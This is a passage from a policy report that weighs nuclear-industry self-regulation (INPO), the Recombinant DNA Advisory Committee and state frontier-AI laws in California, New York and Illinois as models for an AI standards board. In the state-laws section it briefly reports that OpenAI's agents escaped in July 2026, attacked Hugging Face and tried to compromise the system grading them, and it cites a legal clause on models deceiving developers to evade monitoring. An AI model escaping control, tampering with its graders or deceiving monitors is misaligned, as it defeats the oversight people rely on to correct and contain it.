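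The strongest argument for SAFA is speed. The three companies could have a board running within months of their first serious discussions, while Congress has yet to pass any of its proposals. SAFA could also pay salaries that government can't. The Accord's signatories have to hire external auditors by 31 December, but there is no common test of whether those auditors are any good. SAFA's certificates would come too late for the first appointments but could improve the next ones.

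Voluntary standards set by a private body can become binding, although this took more than three decades in the electricity industry. American utilities created a reliability council in 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the north-east. Members were free to ignore its standards, and it eventually asked Congress to make them enforceable. Congress did so in 2005, two years after another blackout cut power to about 50 million people. The council's expertise then became the basis of a compulsory system under a federal regulator.

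Amodei's November plan would give SAFA a route to something similar by letting the government license private organisations to test and audit models. SAFA could apply for a licence, and the government could refuse it if the founders still controlled the board. Until Congress passes such a law, SAFA can make careful labs easier to recognise, but it can't stop a member that is willing to leave.

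## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: an industry board beside a strong regulator

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to a private safety board, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law requires it to join. INPO inspects and grades reactors, and in 1988 it helped force out a utility's president. The labs planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would need similar power over its members. Much of INPO's power comes from an insurer and from a federal regulator that can shut down a reactor.

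### Why the utilities founded it

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and its operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with the plant. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) links the accident to 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence, though rising costs would have ended some of those projects anyway.

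Before the accident at Three Mile Island, each utility had mostly kept to itself. Afterwards, the utilities saw that the public would judge all of them by the worst, and that one more accident could close the whole industry. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from this fear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an example of how the fear changed their behaviour. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

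The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict rules from the government. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded INPO. Much of what outsiders know about its methods comes from *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. That commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

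### How INPO puts pressure on its members

INPO sends about 20 people to inspect a plant. Roughly a third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other companies who come for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks and then spend two weeks on site. They judge both how well the equipment works and how well managers find and correct problems. As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

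INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award. Weak plants also get help, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities.

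GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, points out that INPO has no legal authority over the utilities. But the utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), charges less for plants with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and it would probably lose its cover. None has ever tried. Federal rules also require plant owners to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so a utility without cover would risk losing its licence.

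The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, provides the strongest pressure. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

The utilities pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, and it matches industry salaries. Its president answers to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives, so the companies it inspects can overrule it. This would be a serious flaw if they didn't have good reason to fear each other's accidents.

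### Peach Bottom: three years from warning to resignation

The best-known test of INPO's power came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter, which the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's leaders. A year later it gave the plant a 5. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant kept running. Pate met privately with the company's chief executive and chief operating officer in April 1986, and the grade improved to 4 that autumn.

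The NRC shut the plant on 31 March 1987 after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had first told the utility's managers, without success. Employees and contractors later described rubber-band fights, video games and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

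Pate's chronology suggests that INPO had identified the management problem years before the shutdown but couldn't make the company fix it, and that whistleblowers and a regulator were needed to close the plant. The oil spill commission gives INPO more credit, saying its concerns prompted the shutdown.

INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. In September 1987 it gave Peach Bottom another 5. Pate then bypassed the chief executive and wrote to the director who chaired a special committee of the company's board, calling the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blaming senior management. He also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, about three weeks after the letter, according to the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Other executives also lost their jobs.

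The letter probably mattered, because it told the directors plainly that the managers who had caused the problem couldn't be expected to fix it. But the NRC had been criticising the same executives since 1986, and the company couldn't restart the plant without the NRC's approval.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the mid-1990s it had about one. Reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 88% in 2000. A plant that rarely breaks down is usually well run, though output isn't a direct measure of safety.

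Rees concluded from well over a hundred interviews that INPO was a powerful force for this change. Interviews can show how the pressure worked, but people in the industry had an interest in praising an institution they had built. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

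INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's. All the utilities joined, so there are no comparable plants without INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after the same accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protest movements, regulation and enforcement. In the 1990s several states also opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners another reason to keep reactors running. INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit, because it examined management and training more closely than the NRC did, but nobody has shown how large a share.

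### Davis-Besse and the problem of secrecy

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the cooling water, which is under high pressure when the reactor runs. The corrosion had developed over several years, so INPO's inspectors would have visited more than once during that time.

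The NRC failed too. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the plant for an inspection, but the agency let the owner, FirstEnergy, keep running it until February 2002. Two sets of inspectors offer less protection than they seem to if both accept the same company's assurances.

INPO and the NRC offer even less if one relies on the other. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from the Project On Government Oversight, argued that the industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC lacked the resources or the commitment to do it. Camacho reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has now cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to reduce plant inspections. Reducing them would be a mistake if utilities listen to INPO partly because they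 fear the NRC.

Outsiders can't easily find out what INPO told FirstEnergy before 2002, because INPO keeps its assessments confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public interest group because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial, and the secrecy makes that harder to judge.

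Confidentiality does encourage people to admit mistakes. An AI board would also have good reason to keep some findings secret, since a detailed report on a model's cyber skills could help an attacker. But it could still tell the public more than INPO does. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving detailed findings to the lab and classifying the most dangerous details.

### Would the model work for frontier AI?

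Several writers want AI companies to learn from INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. Trout thinks the Forum might be the beginning of an INPO but has a very long way to go. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, seems more doubtful that others can copy it. The full title of his CISAC talk at Stanford, *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, includes the question of why the model can't be replicated.

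The oil industry's attempt at a safety institute supports Ellis's doubts. The oil spill commission wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, but in 2011 the industry set it up inside the lobby group.

INPO had at least five advantages, and frontier AI has only some of them.

The AI companies do share a reputation to some extent. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls them "hostages of one another", and a disaster at one lab could bring strict rules for all of them. But a rival's accident could also bring a lab new customers, because many businesses can switch to another AI model, whereas a household in 1979 couldn't switch to a safer utility. Bhardwaj also worries that if one company is reckless, others may feel compelled to follow. Utilities had much less reason to copy a careless neighbour.

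Companies may also not take a shared risk seriously until there is a disaster. Trout notes that in 1975 Congress made every reactor owner liable for part of the cost of a major accident at any plant, yet the utilities didn't create an effective board until after Three Mile Island. None of the AI agents' escapes so far has done comparable damage to the AI industry.

Direct competition is a bigger obstacle. In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies and sold electricity at prices set by state regulators, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. An AI board could use inspectors from non-profits and universities instead, but it would lose some of the peer pressure and practical knowledge that make INPO effective. INPO survived the arrival of competition in electricity markets in the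 1990s, which suggests that an established board can cope with it, but it is harder to start one when the companies are already competing intensely.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the NRC, only the White House's improvised restrictions of summer 2026. *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay from that June, argues that the government had in effect created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the government. A board could warn officials about a dangerous lab, but neither the board nor the lab could predict what would happen next. Under a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, only the government would impose binding consequences, which is close to how the NRC and INPO divide the work.

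AI is also a less mature technology than nuclear power was in 1979, when American utilities had about 400 reactor-years of experience with a small number of designs. AI models change every few months. Because a single test result goes out of date quickly, Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a lab's processes and its continuous monitoring. INPO's inspectors similarly judge how people run a plant. An AI board could begin with how labs isolate dangerous tests from the internet. Ordinary computer security already offers good practices for this, and OpenAI failed at it in July.

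INPO's last advantage was a closed group of members. In 2010 it dealt with only 26 utilities, all under one national regulator, and almost nobody was trying to enter the industry. New companies are now entering, and INPO is having trouble getting them to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. Some start-ups see it as more red tape. Frontier AI has the same problem on a larger scale, with Meta outside the planned standards authority and strong Chinese developers outside American jurisdiction. Peer inspection is possible across borders, since INPO's partner, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, organises it internationally.

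Congress could supply some of what is missing by requiring insurance. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes making developers buy cover for catastrophic risks, preferably from an insurer they own together. The insurer could set safety conditions, as NEIL does, and a lab that rejected them would lose the cover it needed to operate. The proposal is promising because labs that shared an insurer would each have a financial stake in the others' safety. A regulator would still have to enforce the requirement, and insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices.

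Suppose the company with the dangerous cyber model belonged to an AI version of INPO. Inspectors could confirm the danger, and the heads of other labs could call its chief executive to object, though they would benefit from a competitor's delay. The company could still release the model next week. INPO's methods are good at improving a badly run organisation over months or years, but to stop this release the inspectors would need a regulator that could act within days.

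## The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee: a research board started by scientists and adopted by a funder

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of genetic experiment, and apparently everyone did. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued safety rules for the laboratories it funded. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which at first consisted almost entirely of scientists, drafted them. RAC could judge experiments before they began, whereas INPO's inspectors judge power plants already running. That brought RAC closer to the strongest power an AI board could have, halting a line of research.

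### From a phone call to a set of rules

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice together DNA from two viruses, one of which caused tumours in hamsters. His group might then have put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. Fredrickson (1991) tells this story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He became NIH's director in 1975, so he took part in the later events he describes.

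By June 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. Researchers at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. He gathered six colleagues for a day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They admitted that the risk was only potential and that the pause would delay worthwhile work. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee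 to write guidelines, and NIH chartered the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the pause was narrow and lasted only about seven months. The people who called for it also had a lot to lose, since they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who led the field. Nobody yet had a product to sell, whereas an AI company that slows down voluntarily may lose customers within weeks.

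About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. Berg had chosen the guests. They argued for three days about which experiments were dangerous, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them that an injured worker might sue them and that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

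The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. They proposed that most work could resume with safeguards that matched the risk, but that some experiments would have to wait. Only four or five people voted against the statement. RAC held its first meeting the next day and adopted it as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

RAC finished its own draft guidelines in December 1975. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, which the law didn't require, and NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned a few experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers (P4). Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

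### Authority that came with the money

Congress had never given NIH a general power to regulate research, and Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* emphasises that the guidelines lacked the legal force of regulations. But NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could suspend or cancel the grants of anyone who broke the rules.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reviewed the system in 1981. By then, a university that took any NIH money for recombinant DNA had to follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA work, including projects funded by others. NIH could cut off all of the university's recombinant DNA grants over a single violation, which gave administrators a strong reason to monitor their scientists.

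A university consented to the rules by accepting an NIH grant. The consent wasn't entirely free, because few biologists could have replaced NIH's money, but a public funder has a recognised right to set conditions on what it pays for. RAC only advised NIH's director, who made the decisions. The health secretary, a cabinet member, could overrule the director.

Biosafety committees at each institution did most of the daily work. A committee needed at least five members, and by 1981 at least a fifth of them had to come from outside the institution. Members couldn't review their own projects, but they often reviewed their colleagues' projects. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found sloppy procedures and young researchers who thought it "almost chic" not to know the rules. The Office of Technology Assessment counted three known violations by 1981, none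 of them dangerous. It couldn't tell whether the count was low because scientists were obeying the rules or because nobody was reporting violations.

Central review caught at least one serious omission. An applicant failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. A RAC member happened to know the species, and RAC rejected the experiment.

### The companies that took no grants

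A company that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines. A committee of federal agencies concluded in March 1977 that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research, and recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, but none became law.

The safety standards themselves caused little dispute, since most of the bills would have extended NIH's. But many scientists had come to believe they had exaggerated the danger. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 people signed a letter against Senator Edward Kennedy's bill in June 1977, at the conference series that had raised the alarm four years earlier. Supporters of legislation also disagreed about whether towns should be free to set stricter rules. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* adds that the bills failed partly because NIH's system was working. A board without full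 legal powers can therefore make legislation less likely by doing its job well, which is one of the objections to the AI companies' planned standards authority.

In May 1979 RAC's members voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favor of compulsory rules for institutions without NIH funding. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, chose a voluntary scheme instead. Companies could register their own biosafety committees and ask NIH to approve large-scale work, but NIH couldn't punish a company that broke the rules. Patricia King, a lawyer on RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because RAC would seem to be approving projects it had no authority over. RAC also reviewed industrial plans for more than a year before it had a member who understood industrial fermentation.

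Companies still had reasons to cooperate. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably treat the guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Drug companies already took similar precautions to keep their products pure, and a scandal could have revived the bills in Congress.

These reasons were enough for some companies. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) found that only about half of the companies doing this research had registered a committee. Those that had registered followed the rules more closely than public institutions did. For example, 73% of their committees had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% of public ones. But careful companies were probably the most likely to register, so the figures are weak evidence about the other half.

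### Cambridge and the question of who should judge

Before NIH issued the guidelines, critics objected that scientists were judging their own work. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter to Asilomar saying that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the field wisely alone. The participants never formally discussed the letter. *Germ Line Gene Editing* recounts Kennedy's complaint that the participants had made public policy in private. When RAC completed the first guidelines, only one of its members wasn't a scientist.

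The committee had also started without any specialists in infectious disease. Fredrickson later regretted this, because such specialists knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The narrow membership probably made the first rules stricter than necessary, which hurt the biologists too.

The strongest challenge came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper in June 1976 and called public hearings (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). He asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The council then imposed a three-month moratorium. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, while Time's *Doomsday* describes an agreement by Harvard and MIT to stop only P3 research.

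The council also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some precautions beyond those NIH required. The council agreed, but it banned P4 work and set up a city committee to supervise the universities' own committees. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city had forbidden research that NIH allowed. The residents' recommendation was still fairly close to NIH's rules, which suggests that ordinary people can judge a technical risk sensibly if they have time to hear the evidence.

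Cambridge relied on its power to protect public health, so it could regulate companies that NIH couldn't. When the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory there in 1980, it emerged that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. Biogen helped to revise the rules and accepted inspections and fees. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance, but met so much opposition that it gave up and eventually moved to Cambridge.

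Scheffler argues that companies came to value settled local rules because such rules made a sudden ban less likely. But both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and some companies in California chose towns they expected to be more lenient.

Califano reorganised RAC in late 1978 and took over from NIH's director the power to appoint its members. By September 1980 the committee had nine specialists in molecular biology and similar fields, seven other scientists, and eight people from fields such as law, public policy and public health. This addressed much of the criticism of its membership. But NIH remained in charge, and its mission was to promote biomedical research. Its director said in 1980 that NIH must avoid the role of regulator. The Office of Technology Assessment sensibly suggested that another agency might be better placed to oversee the rules.

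### Learning or capture?

NIH relaxed the rules quickly. By the end of 1980 scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97% needed no federal registration or review. There is reason to suspect capture, because the people who wanted to do the research had pressed for these changes and the agency that granted them wanted the research to succeed.

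Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, though, also requires that policy moved away from the public interest, and most of the evidence suggests it did not. In 1977 specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. By 1991, when Fredrickson looked back on Asilomar, none of the disasters feared there had happened. From 1979 NIH also had to publish major changes for comment and find that they posed no significant risk. NIH therefore seems to have lowered containment levels because it had learned that the risks were smaller than feared.

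In November 1980 NIH abolished the document in which institutions certified that their riskier experiments followed the rules. This change is harder to defend, because evidence that a bacterium is harmless justifies relaxing precautions but is no reason for NIH to know less about whether laboratories were taking them.

In the 1980s RAC began to review experiments that transferred genes into human patients. NIH proposed abolishing it in 1996, but it survived, and it gained authority after Jesse Gelsinger, a teenage volunteer in a gene therapy trial, died in 1999. In April 2019 RAC, by then 45 years old, stopped reviewing individual trials and became a general advisory committee on new biotechnologies, according to BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019). NIH (2019) explained that researchers were reporting the same information to other regulators. Unlike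 RAC, the Food and Drug Administration has the legal power to stop a trial, so patients kept their main protection. The public lost more because, as Young points out, NIH also closed its national database of gene transfer studies. The local biosafety committees and the guidelines remain.

### Who could set conditions on AI research?

In February 2025 about 300 people returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting on the future of biotechnology, including its combination with AI. They produced "entreaties", each needing support from at least 10% of those present, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Inf'OGM (2025), a critic of genetic engineering, reports that the participants failed to agree on a joint statement. One participant complained on the campaign site GMWatch that most of the others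 worked in biotechnology, much as critics had in 1975.

The first Asilomar meeting mattered because a funder was ready to turn the meeting's statement into conditions on grants. AI researchers could hold a similar meeting, but no funder pays for most frontier AI research the way NIH paid for biology. Conditions on public grants would mainly bind universities, which train few of the most capable models.

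Suppliers of computing power come closest to having the leverage NIH had. A lab needs chips and data centres long before it has anything to sell, so suppliers could stop research as well as a release. But cloud providers profit from the labs they would have to refuse, whereas NIH could cancel a grant and give the money to someone else. A government would need legal authority to order suppliers to enforce safety rules.

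National laboratories have secret knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons that companies need for some safety tests. The laboratories could set safety conditions for sharing it, though a company could do most of its research without their help. Publishers have even less influence. A biologist in the 1970s needed journal articles to get a job and the next grant, but AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret and can post the rest online themselves.

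Government purchasers are the most promising substitute for NIH. They can usually buy from another company, and they could copy NIH's best idea by applying the condition to the whole organisation. A company that sold any AI to the federal government would have to follow the board's rules in all its frontier research, including work on models the government never buys. But a leading lab depends much less on federal contracts than a biologist depended on NIH.

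The law also limits what a president can demand from contractors. Federal appeals courts blocked an order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 because they found that it probably went beyond the president's power over purchasing. A safety condition on the product would be easier to defend than one on all of a company's research, and Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law.

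The RAC couldn't have stopped the company that wants to release its cyber model next week, because no grant paid for the model. A purchasing condition would at least let the government threaten all of the company's federal contracts, most of which the government can end at its own convenience. The company would have to decide whether a few weeks' lead over its competitor was worth risking those contracts.

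## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: authority below the national government

American states, and the cities they empower, have a general power to protect public health and safety, which is why Cambridge could inspect laboratories that NIH couldn't. California, New York and Illinois have now used that power to regulate frontier AI. Their elected legislatures passed laws that bind large developers whether or not the developers agree. These laws therefore have much stronger legitimacy by origin than the Accord or the labs' planned standards authority, but they mostly require disclosure.

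### What the three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded lab with no revenue yet could therefore train a frontier model and avoid most of these duties.

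A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

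The developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, it sends the state a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. Employees who report dangers are legally protected from retaliation.

New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds and most of its definitions. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law goes a significant step further than the other two because it requires developers to hire an independent auditor.

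| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
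| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who pays for oversight | The state | Large developers | Large developers |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. All three states also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger.

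All three laws count a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' attempt to compromise the system grading them might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether it met nearly any of these conditions.

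### How close New York and Illinois come to a board

New York's new office is the closest thing to a governance board in American law. It can write rules to carry out the act, require further reports and charge large developers for its costs. Starting in January, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay their share of those costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

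The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details. The act doesn't let the office reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the filing requirement is weaker than a licence. A developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes. The penalty comes to $365,000 a year, only about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's powers broad, which is true of its powers over disclosure, but each developer still writes its own safety rules.

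Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has followed its framework and the act's other publication rules, but not whether the framework is strict enough. They will see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. Those rules would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but probably not from relying on the developer for a large contract, such as Accenture's $1 billion agreement with Anthropic. The developer chooses the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice.

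The company with the dangerous cyber model would be subject to all three laws if it released the model in 2028. It would have to publish a summary of the bad test result by the day of release, and a false summary would break the law. If its framework ruled out releasing such a model, the attorneys general could seek fines. If the framework left the decision to the chief executive, the release would probably be lawful. No official in any of the three states could order the company to delay the release.

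### California's list of approved auditors

California has the reverse of Illinois's arrangement. It will approve auditors, but no developer has to hire one.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the first version of the idea, in which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would be immune from civil lawsuits over harm those models caused. Immunity would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification. It would also have encouraged them to seek the most lenient certifier, and left people harmed by a model without compensation when a certifier made a mistake.

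By June 2026 the bill centred instead on a seven-member state commission on AI standards. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that the commission would have written a minimum standard and an advanced one. Auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would have applied the advanced standard. The commission's members would have included two people from AI businesses, an academic, a representative of workers and the attorney general. The commission would have been close to a governance board, although its standards were voluntary.

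The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. It also warned that the standards might become binding in practice without the public comment and court review that regulations normally receive. The second objection deserved an answer, and the committee suggested tying the standards to the normal procedure for regulations.

The commission was no longer in the bill when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the published standards will be relevant but not conclusive. This gives developers some reason to hire an IVO, but much less than immunity would.

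Newsom signed a companion bill the same day. It creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 2029, auditors must register before selling any audit the law covers, and the state can remove those who break its independence rules. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, roughly what Congress set aside for CAISI in 2024.

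Other states are moving more slowly. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a study of IVOs, and Ohio's bill to license them was in committee in May. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813.

### What the laws lost on the way

California had nearly created a board two years earlier. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, included a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and mandatory annual audits. Several large AI companies and investors lobbied against the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor. An early version of SB 53 also required annual audits, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement.

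New York's law changed more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A board would need that power to stop the dangerous cyber model, but the final text omits it. The maximum fines also fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

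Governor Kathy Hochul justified the amendments by saying the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the changes brought it into line with California's law. Consistency helps companies that operate in both states, but it didn't require removing the ban on dangerous releases, because nothing in California's law conflicts with such a ban.

Illinois kept the audits in its bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others about auditors' qualifications and trade secrets. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill.

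Trade associations have been more hostile than those two labs. In California, several opposed AB 1405, arguing that there were no agreed standards for AI auditing and nobody to discipline bad auditors. One of them, TechNet, then opposed SB 813, which was meant to supply both, saying it would add to a patchwork of state rules. BSA, which represents software companies, warned that California might diverge from international standards. Each objection is reasonable by itself, but if all were accepted, no state could start regulating. Lobbying probably weakened these laws, though the governors also had doubts, and it is unclear from the record which mattered more.

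### What a state may impose on a national market

A state can regulate what companies sell to its residents even if the companies are based elsewhere. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this two limits on state laws. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, and it may not burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies.

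In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The ban treated local farmers no better than anyone else, and the Court held that changing how farmers worked elsewhere was not enough to strike it down. The AI laws also treat developers the same wherever they are based. California has an extra claim to regulate OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because all four have their headquarters there.

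A 1959 case suggests how a state board's rules could be struck down. The Supreme Court rejected an Illinois rule that lorries must have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a lorry passing through both states would have had to change them on the way, and Illinois hadn't shown that curved ones were safer. The AI laws' reporting deadlines don't conflict like this, because a developer can satisfy all three states by reporting within 72 hours. But if each state set its own safety test, a model might have to behave differently in each.

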